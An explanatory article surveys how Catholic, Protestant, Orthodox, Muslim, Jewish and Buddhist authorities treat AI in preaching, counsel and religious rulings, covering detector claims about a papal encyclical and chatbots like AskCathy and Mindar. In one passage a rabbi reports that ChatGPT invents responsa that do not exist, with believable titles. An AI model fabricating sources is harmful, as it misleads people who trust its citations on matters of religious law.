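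Zhang checked several innocent explanations. Papal prose alone probably doesn't trigger Pangram, since it flagged neither the earlier encyclicals he tried nor Leo's speech at the launch. Translation probably isn't the cause either, since Pangram flagged even more of the Italian version. When Zhang had three AI models translate part of an older encyclical from Italian, Pangram classified the results as human.

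How much this proves depends on whether a detector's mistakes are independent. If they are, and it wrongly flags one human passage in a thousand, then dividing the letter into about a hundred passages would give roughly a one in ten chance of a single false alarm, and several would be very unlikely. But if a drafter happens to write the way chatbots do, the detector may wrongly flag one paragraph after another for the same reason. Such drafters surely exist, because language models learned their habits from formal human prose.

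The tests on older encyclicals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because those texts are widely available online and Pangram's makers may have trained it on them as examples of human writing. The launch speech is a better comparison because it was new, but speeches differ from encyclicals, and Leo may have had different help with it.

It seems more likely than not that somebody used AI on the wording of some passages. The evidence can't show whether that person asked a chatbot to draft a paragraph or wrote one and had it polished. The evidence that the chatbot was Claude is weaker still, resting mostly on one adverb and Zhang's impression of the style. Zhang thinks people supplied most of the arguments and the theology. The Next Web's *To prove the anti-AI Pope’s words were human, his camp used AI* reports that the Vatican never confirmed the claim and nobody has proved it.

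Proudly Human (2026), an Australian company that certifies human-made work, announced on 21 July that it had verified *Maps of Hope*, a collection of Leo's speeches and writings on education and AI. The Australian Catholic University had produced the book with the Vatican's culture and education department. According to CathNews (2026), the company's founder, Alan Finkel, approached the university and offered the check. The certificate is for this book, not the encyclical, but several headlines gave the impression that the Vatican had used it to answer Zhang. For example, the headline of Loupia (2026), *Le Vatican utilise un détecteur d’IA pour prouver que l’encyclique anti-IA*, claimed that the Vatican had used a detector to prove the encyclical authentic.

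To get the certificate, authors prove who they are and declare that AI wrote neither the first draft nor any of the sentences. The company then runs the text through four or five detectors and averages the results. Finkel called the collection "basically purely human". Even if he is right, this has no bearing on who wrote paragraph 7 of the encyclical. Anyone who thinks detectors are too unreliable to show that the Vatican used AI can't consistently cite them as evidence that it didn't.

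If Zhang is right, the letter is still Leo's, like a speech an aide wrote for him, and Catholics would owe it the same religious assent. It would still be embarrassing, because in January he complained about "anonymous products, without authorship, without love", according to USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*.

Careful readers would also face a smaller problem. They judge what a pope means partly from his wording, and if a chatbot generated a striking phrase and a busy official left it in, the phrase would be poor evidence of what Leo wanted to stress. The Vatican could resolve this by explaining who drafted the letter and what software they used.

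## What have other Christian churches said about AI that preaches or counsels?

Protestant ministers face the same temptation to use AI as Catholic priests. In a 2026 survey of American Protestant pastors by Lifeway Research, 10 per cent said they used AI regularly and another 32 per cent were experimenting with it, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). The churches that have published guidance mostly let ministers use AI for research, but don't want it to replace a human counsellor or pass for a minister. Their reasons differ because they disagree about where religious authority comes from.

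### The official texts

- **Southern Baptist Convention.** Delegates from this American body, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed a resolution in June 2023. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* asks people to use AI in "honest, transparent, and Christlike ways" but doesn't mention sermons. Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) does. It came from a meeting of invited leaders, with the support of all six Southern Baptist seminary presidents, and not from a vote of the delegates.
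- **The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.** On 16 December 2025 the church added a section on AI to its General Handbook. Its highest leaders, the First Presidency and the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, oversee the handbook, so this is church policy.
- **Methodist Church in Britain.** The Conference, which governs the church, debated a report on AI in June 2026. It adopted recommendations for new guidance and for training ministers, according to the Methodist Church's *Methodist Conference debates AI* (2026).
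- **Orthodox Church of Kazakhstan.** This church belongs to the Moscow Patriarchate. Its public relations department issued a statement on "artificial priests" on 5 May 2026.
- **Russian Orthodox Church.** As of December 2025 it had no single document on AI and no decision by a council of the whole church, according to OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI*. Its Supreme Church Council had heard a report on the subject that June, as the Moscow Patriarchate's *Le patriarche Cyrille préside une séance du Haut-Conseil ecclésiastique* (2025) records. On preaching, only spokesmen and individual clergy have given answers.

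| Church | May AI help with a sermon? | May it give spiritual counsel? | May it speak as a minister or as Jesus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Baptists (Brentwood Statement) | Yes, openly, if the result is the minister's own work | Not in place of a person | Not as a minister; silent on Jesus |
| Latter-day Saints | Yes, for research, editing and translation | Leaders should not rely on it for sensitive advice | No cloned voices of leaders and no AI images of Jesus |
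| British Methodists (report to the Conference) | Yes, if the preacher is fully engaged | Not in place of human listening | Not as a minister; silent on Jesus |
| Orthodox Church of Kazakhstan | Yes, for preparing materials | Not in the Church's name without a real priest | Not as a priest; silent on Jesus |
| Russian Orthodox Church | No rule; a spokesman accepts it for finding material | No rule | No rule |

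### Scripture alone

Southern Baptists hold that the Bible is the final authority on faith, so any member can check a sermon against it. This makes it harder to say what is wrong with an AI sermon, because the congregation hears nothing false if a program correctly explains a passage of Paul's letter to the Romans.

The Brentwood Statement therefore relies on what the Bible requires of the preacher. Paul wrote that a church leader must be "above reproach", and the statement infers from this that ministers should be open with their colleagues and congregations about how they use AI, and that anything carrying a minister's name must be the minister's own work. It also says that the Holy Spirit uses the Bible to change the teacher as well as the listeners. This is close to Leo's remark about muscles, since a pastor who doesn't study the text loses something even if the congregation doesn't notice.

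The drafters accept that ministers may use AI for brainstorming, research, writing and editing if they do so wisely, but it is still unclear how much of a draft AI may supply. A pastor who announced that AI had written a whole sermon would be honest, but would still be going against their warning about "outsourcing". They are firmer about counsel, saying that AI should "never replace counseling, personal discipleship, and mentoring" because it is impersonal, however well it imitates human connection. They say AI may help communicate the Christian message, but it is not a "minister of reconciliation".

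None of this binds anyone, including the resolutions that delegates vote on. A former head of the convention's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that resolutions are "not binding on the conscience of any Southern Baptist". Other evangelicals also have difficulty setting binding rules. At a conference in Athens in May 2026, several religious leaders admired the Latter-day Saints' rules but doubted that they could adopt similar ones without a central authority, according to Deseret News (2026), a newspaper the Latter-day Saint church owns.

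The *Artificial Intelligence Report* (2026), by a working group of the Methodist Church in Britain, starts from the belief that God made human beings in his image and asks which tasks therefore need a person. Preaching and praying seemed obvious answers to the group, which added that writing a sermon matters as much as delivering it. The report says AI may help with wording, but AI tools "do not exercise ministry in themselves".

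The group also warns Christians against tying the image of God to whatever machines can't yet do. Some believers once found a place for God in whatever science couldn't explain, and that place shrank as science advanced. If Christians define the image of God by what machines lack, it will shrink in the same way as machines improve. The Southern Baptist resolution avoids this problem by saying, much as Leo does, that human worth is "not rooted in what we do". The Brentwood Statement is more vulnerable to it when it complains that chatbots are impersonal, because a future system might seem less impersonal than a tired pastor.

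Methodists were already using AI when the group met. It surveyed 291 people, all volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in the subject. About half the ministers and lay leaders used AI in their role, for work including sermons, prayers and administration, but very few used it for pastoral care. Izzy Solomon, who ran the survey, met a woman who had ChatGPT write her prayers because she "didn't want to embarrass anyone with a jumbled prayer". Solomon's answer was that prayer is supposed to be messy. That answers the woman's worry well, but it may not help someone who can't find any words at all, and some respondents thought AI could help such people.

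### Personal revelation

Latter-day Saints believe that God still gives revelation, to the church's prophet and apostles and to ordinary members through the Holy Ghost. Partly for this reason, many other churches don't accept Latter-day Saints as Christians. Members take turns giving the talks at Sunday services, so a rule about sermons affects nearly all of them.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints says in its handbook that AI can't replace divine inspiration or the effort people must make to receive it (*Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month earlier, Gerrit Gong, one of the church's Twelve Apostles, had been stricter about the general conference, where church leaders address members twice a year. He asked speakers not to use AI for either first drafts or final versions, Deseret News (2025) reported. He set no rule for Sunday talks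 but said members won't grow spiritually if AI writes their talks.

The church's argument is about effort, so the church doesn't have to claim that what AI writes is false. A member who reads a commentary may feel the Holy Ghost confirm that a sentence in it is true, and the same could presumably happen with a sentence from a chatbot. According to the full text of the handbook section, reproduced by the unofficial site LDS365, people who study and pray invite the Spirit to inspire them. Gong made a similar point in a June 2026 video: "There is no substitute for studying it out in your own mind" (Deseret News (2026)). This explains why the handbook allows editing, since by then the speaker has already studied and prayed. The argument gives less clear guidance for a member who prays over an AI draft for a week.

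The handbook tells leaders not to rely on AI when they advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters, but it doesn't tell members to stop asking chatbots themselves. The church also offers an AI search assistant for the handbook. According to Church News (2025), it summarises relevant passages and gives links so users can verify the answers.

An outside group, the B.H. Roberts Foundation, runs a more ambitious program called LDSBot, which had held 900,000 conversations by November 2025. Its creator, Josh Coates, said that over 90 per cent of users sincerely wanted information about faith, scripture, policy or doctrine. One of them, who wanted to serve as a missionary, asked whether it was enough to believe and hope that God was real without knowing it, a question that a handbook search can't settle. Coates thinks such people want a preliminary answer before they talk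 to a church leader. That may be true of many of them, but he didn't say how many later did.

The church also bars AI-generated pictures of God the Father or Jesus from its own work, and it will not clone its leaders' voices. The rule on voices matters particularly because the church's members expect new revelation. Latter-day Saints who hear the prophet's cloned voice announce something new can't dismiss it just because it is new, whereas Catholics who hear a fake pope announce a new doctrine can compare it with centuries of earlier teaching.

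### Ordained succession

Orthodox Christians, like Catholics, believe in apostolic succession, an unbroken line of bishops ordained by earlier bishops, going back to the apostles. A priest's standing comes from being ordained by a bishop in that line. By this reasoning, an AI priest is an impostor even if its answers are good and contain nothing false.

The Orthodox Church of Kazakhstan's *Statement of the Department for Public Relations* (2026) says the image of a priest is tied to the sacrament of priesthood and to a particular man's responsibility before God, and is "not a media construct". It says preaching or guidance that uses priestly authority must come from "a real, canonically ordained clergyman". The department rejects any AI-generated image of clergy, partly because fraudsters were using such images to collect money for supposed charities. It accepts AI for translation and preparing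 materials.

Vladimir Legoyda, who heads the Moscow Patriarchate's department for relations with society and the media, is less strict about the pictures than the Kazakh statement, which makes no exception for jokes. In OrthoChristian's *There Are Areas Where Artificial Intelligence Should Not Be Allowed*, he recalls a video in which someone asks an AI-generated priest which hymns should not be sung at funerals, and the priest replies, "Take me with you." Legoyda found it mildly funny and wasn't sure it counted as religious content.

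Legoyda said in May 2026 that AI may help a priest find material for a sermon, but that the sermon must remain the priest's living, personal word, according to www1.ru's *Neural networks will not replace a priest* (2026). A spokesman for the Moscow diocese had gone further in 2023 and predicted that no clergyman would use AI sermons with believers, according to www1.ru's *The Russian Orthodox Church will not use neural networks to write texts* (2023). Ordination doesn't explain either man's view, because a priest who reads out an AI text is still validly ordained. Like Leo, they also need to argue that a sermon should come from the preacher's own faith.

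The priest Tarasiy Borozenets, in his survey of Orthodox opinion, treats "digital priests" and chatbots for confession as a red line, but some Orthodox institutions have released chatbots that come close to it. The Tuman monastery in Serbia launched Tumanko, a chatbot with a priest-like figure in a black robe, which drew more than 800,000 interactions in its first 24 hours and crashed the servers. Tumanko only provides information about the church and its history. Bogdanovski reports in *AI Jesus?* that a diocese in Athens, the Metropolis of Nea Ionia, then became the first major church institution to release a fully endorsed chatbot, called LOGOS. The Kazakh department would presumably object to Tumanko's robe, but its statement has no force in Serbia or Greece because Orthodox churches govern themselves.

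### Churches that have not ruled on AI preaching

Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople is the most senior Orthodox bishop, though he does not have a pope's power over the other Orthodox churches. He has often talked about AI. In May 2025 he warned of an "impending robotocracy" (Gatopoulos and Giannakouris, 2025, *Orthodox Church leader says faith is humanity's safeguard against the 'impending robotocracy'*), and a year later he said that "life is not digital". Orthodox Times' *Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew on AI* (2026) collects his remarks since late 2024, and none of them is about sermons, confession or chatbots.

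The Church of England appears to have no national rule on AI sermons either. Its governing assembly, the General Synod, debated AI in February 2024, but the motion it passed affirmed the "dignity and value of purposeful work", according to the Church of England (2024). An Archbishop of Canterbury endorsed the Rome Call, but that pledge doesn't cover worship. Some guidance exists below the national level. The Diocese of York has a working group on AI and offers parish councils a policy document that starts from their legal duties as charities.

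A motion at the Anglican Church of Canada's 2025 General Synod proposed a task force on AI ethics. Its background notes asked, "Is it acceptable to preach a sermon written entirely by ChatGPT?" The Synod left the question open when it referred the motion to its council, according to the church's *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Church* (2025).

The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches, can't make rules for its members. In 2023, according to the council, its central committee asked them to press governments for regulation and to study the ethics of AI. In June 2026 its moderator, the German Lutheran bishop Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, said the world "urgently" needed a discussion of the rules for AI (World Council of Churches, 2026). Both statements were more about how societies handle AI than about its use in preaching.

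### The service in Fürth

German Protestants tried an AI preacher before most of these texts existed. On 9 June 2023, more than 300 people filled St Paul's church in the Bavarian town of Fürth for a 40-minute service generated almost entirely by ChatGPT. The service was one of hundreds of events at the Kirchentag, a biennial Protestant convention, so it was an experiment, not a church's approval of AI worship.

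Jonas Simmerlein, a theologian at the University of Vienna, told the program that it was a preacher at the convention and asked what a service would look like. He asked for psalms, prayers and a closing blessing, and estimated that about 98 per cent of the result came from the machine. Four avatars on a screen above the altar led the service and preached about leaving the past behind, overcoming the fear of death and trusting in Jesus.

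Global News' *Can chatbots be ministers?* (2023) describes a mixed reception. People laughed when an avatar with a blank face told them they must pray and go to church regularly to keep their faith. Some refused to say the Lord's Prayer aloud with it. One woman found "no heart and no soul". Marc Jansen, a young Lutheran pastor, had expected worse and thought the language worked fairly well, but he felt it lacked emotion and spirituality.

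Simmerlein also surveyed the people who came. Most responses were sceptical, but some people reported spiritual experiences (Simmerlein, 2024, *Sacred Meets Synthetic*). Those reports are awkward for anyone who thinks a machine can't be part of real worship. They don't show that the machine ministered to anyone, though, because the worshippers had also gathered in a church and prayed words that Christians have used for centuries, which could have moved them even if a machine chose the prayers.

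Many of the complaints were about the technology of 2023. Engineers can fix a flat voice and a blank face, and a newer system could probably respond to the laughter. Simmerlein's own objection is harder to address. A pastor lives among the members of her congregation and buries their dead, whereas the program "does not know the congregation". A church could give it details of members' illnesses and divorces, but most churches with written guidance tell people not to enter confidential information into such systems, or to be very careful about it.

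Two years later, a Lutheran church in Finland tried a service created mostly by AI. One worshipper told the Associated Press that it was entertaining but "felt distant" (*What one Finnish church learned from creating a service*).

### AskCathy

AskCathy answers questions about the Episcopal Church, the American branch of Anglicanism. The TryTank Research Institute at Virginia Theological Seminary and the Innovative Ministry Center in Toronto made it and launched it at the church's General Convention in June 2024, but it is not an official church project.

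AskCathy works much like the Catholic search tools, with ChatGPT writing the answers. Its library includes the Book of Common Prayer and more than 1,000 pages from the church's website. That suits a church whose worship follows set texts, since people who need a prayer can get one the church has already approved. AskCathy has a woman's name but, unlike Father Justin, it never claimed to be ordained.

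Tay Moss, one of the developers of the Episcopal Church chatbot Cathy, said it was "not a substitute for a priest" and couldn't tell anyone what to believe. The website said it wasn't equipped for counselling or spiritual guidance, but people ask for guidance anyway. In Religion News Service's *Meet Cathy, the new AI chatbot and Episcopal Church expert*, a reporter asked it about divorce and domestic violence. Its replies included expressions of sorrow, prayers and steps such as making sure people were safe. It often recommended talking to a priest or a professional counsellor. These answers are sensible, but someone who asked such a question would probably feel that they had been counselled.

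Moss considers the low stakes an advantage, because people will ask a program about subjects they are too embarrassed to discuss with a priest. He said users often asked about polyamory. David DeSteno, a psychologist at Northeastern University, worries that the same ease could separate people from clergy. He also thinks a program becomes more persuasive when it seems to understand its users, whatever it tells them.

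A year later, the developers made bolder claims about AskCathy. Lorenzo Lebrija, who runs TryTank, advertised "better pastoral care suggestions" and called the program "your friendly parish AI-in-residence" (Lebrija (2025), in *AskCathy 3.0 is launching this June*). He was writing for church leaders, so he may have meant suggestions for a priest who would then visit the person in trouble. But parishes can put the chatbot on their own websites, where that person can use it directly. Someone who finds it on her own church's page has good reason to think that her priest endorses its answers.

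## What have Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu authorities said about AI as a religious guide?

None of these four religions has a single authority, like the pope, who can speak for all its followers about AI. Jewish and Muslim scholars rule on questions of religious law, and those who have spoken about chatbots mostly agree that software should not give such rulings. Buddhists and Hindus more often go to a teacher for guidance than for a ruling, and some of their temples and teachers have been glad to use machines. Leaders from several of these traditions signed the Rome Call, but that pledge doesn't cover religious advice.

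### What a mufti has to know

A fatwa is an answer to a question about Islamic law, given by a scholar called a mufti. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a page from the Malaysian university UMK, explains that fatwas guide people but are not legally binding. Many governments nevertheless run fatwa offices, and one of the best known is Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta.

Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta says in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that Muslims may not rely on AI for a fatwa. The office was responding to someone who often put religious questions to AI apps and asked whether this was allowed. According to the Arabic version, the Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, issued the ruling on 22 September 2025.

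Ayyad does not object to AI in general. He cites a verse of the Quran in which God puts everything in the heavens and on earth at people's service, and a legal maxim that a means takes the same ruling as its goal. Using AI for a lawful purpose is therefore lawful. But a mufti tells people what God requires of them, and the medieval jurist al-Nawawi called him "the heir of the prophets". A mufti must be an honest and upright Muslim of sound mind who can derive rulings from the sources.

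A chatbot fails that test because it isn't a Muslim, however good its answers are. Oddly, Ayyad gives this little weight. He objects mainly that AI answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings, and that no current program can adjust a ruling to the time, the place and the person as a scholar can. Better software could weaken these objections.

In traditional Islamic law, a husband can end a marriage by declaring it over. Suppose a man texts his wife "you are divorced" during a quarrel, and the next morning he asks a chatbot whether they are still married. A mufti would want to know what the man meant, how angry he was, and whether he had divorced her before, because he can normally take her back after a first or second divorce but not after a third. The answer also depends on the country, since most classical jurists held that three divorces pronounced at once counted as three,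 whereas Egyptian law counts them as one.

In the article *Resolving Family Issues*, ‘Ayyad warns that a chatbot may combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion no qualified scholar would accept, and that someone who reads that a divorce has taken effect may act on it immediately. He also thinks a question about marriage may really call for mediation.

A good program could ask the husband all the right questions, so the argument from missing facts doesn't permanently rule one out. Ayyad's other argument is that AI "does not bear the responsibility of a mufti". The researcher AbdulRahman al-Sharif makes this responsibility a formal condition in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (2026), an article on the website of Jordan's fatwa department. Al-Sharif writes that a mufti must be able to bear the consequences of his verdict, so nobody can attribute a fatwa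 to a machine. Al-Sharif allows a mufti to use AI to collect scholars' opinions or index the evidence, but the mufti must check the results and tell the questioner that the fatwa is human work.

### How far the Muslim rulings go

Ayyad's ruling allows people to consult a chatbot as long as they don't treat its answer as final. He writes in his article that a teenager who asks an AI system a religious question is not necessarily doing anything wrong. His office took the same position on scripture in January 2026, when it forbade relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

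Uzbekistan's official Fatwa Center is stricter. Darakchi's *Can I get answers to religious questions from ChatGPT?* reports that the center holds that Muslims may not even seek religious answers from such tools, though they can use them for technical and general subjects.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, is more permissive, but it was ruling on a broader question. At a session in Doha in May 2025, it declared AI permissible by default, on six conditions. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires, among other things, that the purpose be lawful, that AI bring benefit and prevent harm, and that it not insult religions. The resolution doesn't mention fatwas. The academy also recommended a study of whether AI should have legal personality, an idea Leo opposes.

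Al-Azhar, the Cairo mosque and university that many Sunni Muslims regard as their leading centre of learning, is separate from Dar Al-Ifta. Its Grand Imam, Ahmed al-Tayeb, told a senior UN official in June 2026 that AI without ethical safeguards could undermine human values, according to the Muslim Council of Elders (2026). This general warning did not address whether people should ask a chatbot about religious questions such as divorce. Mostafa Abdel Karim, an Azhar scholar who advises the Grand Mufti, was more specific on television the following month. Comparing fatwas with medicine, he said that people don't go to non-doctors about their bodies, so they shouldn't go to non-specialists about their religion, the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) reported. The comparison may weaken over time because doctors increasingly use AI for diagnosis.

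### The conference in Cairo

A month before Ayyad's ruling, on 12 and 13 August 2025, scholars and officials from more than 80 countries met in Cairo to discuss how to train muftis for an age of AI. Ayyad heads the international association of fatwa authorities that organised the meeting.

The recommendations about technology in *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025), from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, are mostly enthusiastic. They include teaching trainee muftis to use AI, building databases and interactive platforms, and developing AI tools for "moderate fatwa" in many languages. The participants also wanted campaigns to warn the public about AI applications that nobody reviews and to direct people to accredited institutions instead.

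The delegates objected to unsupervised AI. Many of them run the accredited institutions, so they also had an interest in the matter. They described official fatwa bodies as a shield against erroneous fatwas, and a free chatbot can sometimes mislead people, but it also competes with those bodies. Their interest doesn't make the warning wrong, but a Muslim who distrusts a government's religious officials may not find an officially reviewed answer any more reassuring. *Chat GPMufti*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an AI fatwa project Egypt announced in January 2020 had worsened existing tensions between the state and religious leaders, who felt that the state was intruding on the clergy's work.

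Gulf governments control fatwas by law. Omar Habtoor Al Darei, who chairs the United Arab Emirates' Islamic affairs authority, met Ayyad during the conference to discuss closer cooperation, including on AI, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE and Egypt discuss AI integration in fatwa issuance* (2025). Under UAE Legislation's *Federal Law of 2024 Regarding the UAE Council for Fatwa* (2024), the country's fatwa council issues public fatwas and regulates the field. A 2023 UAE schedule of fines, which predates that law, set a penalty of 50,000 dirhams (about $13,600) for practising as a mufti or publishing fatwas without the council's permission. Such a fine could deter an unlicensed preacher in Dubai, but it is harder to collect from a foreign company whose chatbot answers religious questions.

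### The fatwa offices' own software

Several of these bodies already run digital services, and they leave different amounts of the work to people:

- **Egypt.** Dar Al-Ifta launched FatwaPro in June 2022, an app aimed especially at Muslims in Western countries (Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta's *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*).
- **Saudi Arabia.** In May 2025 the authority for religious affairs at the two holy mosques put an updated robot in the Grand Mosque in Mecca. It answers common questions from a store of fatwas that scholars have already verified, Daily Sabah reports. For anything else it connects the pilgrim to a mufti by video, according to Saudi Gazette's *New AI-powered robot enhances pilgrim experience at Grand Mosque in Makkah* (2025).
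- **Qatar.** The religious affairs ministry launched "Live Fatwas AI" in 2025 on Islamweb, a site with hundreds of thousands of fatwas. It has also released an app called FatwaTok for Muslims worldwide, as Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches AI-powered fatwa app FatwaTok* records.
- **Singapore.** The Islamic Religious Council adapted a language model to speed up its own fatwa research. Its scholars keep control of the final rulings (MCCY's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), a minister's reply in parliament).

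Singapore's approach is the easiest to reconcile with Ayyad's ruling, because the public never sees the draft. The Qatari service is harder to judge. *A bold digital step for fatwas* (2025), an editorial in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, asserts that scholarly oversight "guarantees" that every response follows Islamic law, but it gives no error rate and doesn't say whether a scholar reads each answer before the user does.

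The Saudi robot seems safer because a scholar wrote each fatwa it stores. But a fatwa that was right for one questioner can be wrong for the next. Dar Al-Ifta's ruling quotes the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who thought it ignorant to keep applying a ruling based on custom after the custom had changed. That risk matters a lot for questions about divorce and much less for those pilgrims usually ask, such as what to do if they lose count while walking around the Kaaba.

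These projects don't always last. The UAE government dropped its "Virtual Ifta'" service within two years and turned to AI with more commercial uses, CSIS reports.

### The rabbi who is afraid of being wrong

Observant Jews take questions about halakhah, Jewish religious law, to a rabbi qualified to rule on it. He works from the Bible, the Talmud, later codes such as the sixteenth-century Shulchan Aruch, and responsa, which are rabbis' written answers to earlier questions. Orthodox Jews have no single body that can settle a dispute, so a rabbi's standing depends on his learning, his teachers and whether people trust his decisions.

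Aharon Harel, who heads the Moriah Yeshiva in Israel, discussed AI at length in a recent lesson. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that he uses it almost every day but doesn't trust it. He says it has cited responsa that don't exist, with believable titles and references, and that it invents something in answer to nearly every complex question he tries. He keeps using it "because it gets half the things right". This is one man's experience, and other programs may do better, particularly those that search a real library before answering.

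Harel divides a rabbi's work into four parts, and is willing to give AI some of it:

1. Finding information. AI is useful here if the rabbi checks the sources in the books themselves.
2. Deciding between conflicting authorities. Harel won't leave this to AI.
3. Applying the law to a case. AI can suggest where to begin.
4. Developing rulings on new questions. Again it can only offer a start.

He gave an example from the same week, when someone asked him a question he couldn't find in the Shulchan Aruch. AI suggested a promising direction, and he then read earlier and later authorities himself and consulted another rabbi.

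Harel would object even to a program that never invented anything, because a rabbi needs humility and reverence for Heaven as well as knowledge. He says he is "afraid of saying something incorrect" when people ask him a question, and he thinks this fear is part of ruling properly. He doesn't regard a program's apology for an error as humility.

A critic could answer that fear is valuable because it makes a rabbi careful, so a more careful program should be preferable. People also follow rulings by rabbis who died centuries ago and whose fear they never saw. Harel would probably reply that those rabbis had teachers and colleagues who knew them. He also believes God helps a rabbi who prays for guidance, a claim no one can test.

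The Talmud contains a story that may be a better argument against an AI rabbi. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages about whether an oven is ritually clean. He performs miracles to prove his case, and then a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's view stands. If a source that can't be mistaken doesn't get to decide the law, accuracy alone wouldn't entitle a machine to decide it. God has given that work to the sages, who argue with one another. The story still allows a rabbi to use AI to find an argument, which he then defends himself.

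Other Orthodox Jews disagree about whether to use AI and how much. Harel mentioned two articles in the Torah journal *Techumin*, one rejecting the idea of an AI authority and the other exploring what future systems might do, though both advise against relying on today's systems. Brand's *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* ("pasken" means to give a ruling) reports that four Orthodox rabbis on a 2023 podcast, among them Hershel Schachter, doubted that AI could replace human judgement and experience. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) reports that the Skver Hasidim, a strictly Orthodox community, banned AI after ChatGPT appeared and called it a "window into heresy". They fear what their members might read, so even a perfectly accurate chatbot would not remove their objection.

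The HalachaBench project gave AI a rabbinic exam, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026). The article stresses that a rabbi rules in dialogue with a community and considers the questioner's circumstances, which an exam can't test well. A large online library of Jewish texts has launched a chatbot with a more limited purpose, helping users find their way around its collection (Wood, 2026, *Meet your new robot guide to thousands of years of Jewish thought*).

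### Conservative and Reform opinions

Conservative Judaism treats halakhah (Jewish law) as binding but allows it to develop more than Orthodox Judaism does. Its law committee votes on legal opinions, although each rabbi decides for his or her own congregation. On 19 June 2019 the committee voted 18 to 0 to approve Rabbi Daniel Nevins's opinion, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*.

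Nevins wrote before ChatGPT and focused more on machines that act than on machines that answer questions. He applied Jewish law on agents, damages and liability to questions such as who pays when a self-driving car injures someone. In his summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, he concludes that AI may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but "a human must remain responsible", above all in matters of life and death. He also wants to maintain the boundary between human and artificial life. In 2023 he admitted that powerful language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years (New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*).

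His principle would also apply to a chatbot that gives rulings. A rabbi could take advice from it but would be responsible for the result. The committee did not vote on that question in this opinion.

Reform Jews generally treat rabbis' opinions as advice and make the final decision themselves. Asking a chatbot is therefore less dangerous, since even a rabbi's answer wouldn't bind them. The responsa committee of the CCAR, the Reform rabbis' association, has dealt with authorship instead, in the case of a rabbi who thought the works he created with AI were better than what he could produce alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship* allows him to mention his own part but gives him "no right to hide the contribution of the AI program". He could write, for example, "I created this poem using AI." The Brentwood Statement asks Southern Baptist ministers for similar openness.

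### The android at Kodai-ji

Buddhist monks have a detailed legal code that mostly governs their own lives. Laypeople go to them to learn the Buddha's teaching or to hold a funeral. In the early scriptures, the Buddha names no successor and tells his followers to rely on his teaching after his death. Authority is now divided among many separate schools. In Zen, a master traditionally has to recognise a student's understanding before the student may teach.

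Kodai-ji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, unveiled a robot preacher called Mindar in early 2019. The temple built it with roboticists from Osaka University for about a million dollars. Mindar represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, who helps others towards awakening. It has a lifelike silicone face, but much of its metal body is bare, so nobody could mistake it for a human priest. It preaches on the Heart Sutra, a short scripture about the emptiness of all things.

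Tensho Goto, a senior priest at the temple, welcomed the android partly because he hoped it would reach young people who think of temples as places for funerals. He pointed out that a robot doesn't die and can keep accumulating knowledge. He also argued that Buddhists follow a path rather than believe in a god, so it doesn't matter whether a machine or a tree represents the teaching. Tradition gives him some support, because Kannon takes whatever form will help the listener, and the temple could present the android as one of those forms.

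Goto's argument works for statues. Buddhists have used images of Kannon for many centuries without thinking that the wood understands anything, and Mindar is a statue that moves and talks. But people wrote its sermon as a fixed script, and the temple had not let a machine decide what to teach. That makes Mindar closer to Leo's recorded video for teenagers than to the AI pope he refused. Goto hoped that AI would one day make Mindar wiser, which would be a much larger step. Psychologists have since tested how visitors react to Mindar.

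### BuddhaBot in Kyoto and Bhutan

Seiji Kumagai, a scholar of Buddhism at Kyoto University, and his colleagues announced BuddhaBot in 2021. The first version matched a user's question to passages from early scriptures. In 2023 they added ChatGPT to create BuddhaBot Plus, which could explain the passages and apply them to the user's problem. Kumagai wanted to make Buddhism useful again to Japanese people who have little to do with temples outside funerals.

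The second version is more helpful but has the same weakness as the Catholic tools that search Church documents. A user with no Buddhist education may not notice when an explanation departs from the scripture.

Bhutan, whose constitution gives Buddhism a special place, then took an interest. Its central monastic body planned to test an English version with monks before offering it more widely, which is sensible because monks can recognise a bad answer. The plan is bolder than Kodai-ji's, because students in Bhutan's form of Buddhism depend on a personal teacher for initiation and for instruction in advanced practices. A chatbot can explain a text, but nobody has suggested that it could take over the teacher's role.

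Some Buddhists are also less certain than Leo that a machine could never have a mind. In a conversation with scientists in the 1980s, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer, if the computer could support it. He was discussing rebirth, though, and didn't suggest that such a computer would be a qualified teacher.

### Chatbots that speak as Krishna

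Hinduism has no founder or central authority. A Hindu may take guidance from a family priest, the head of a monastery or a guru, and other Hindus may never have heard of these figures. Anyone may publish a commentary on the scriptures, and developers have no central body to ask for permission to build a Hindu chatbot.

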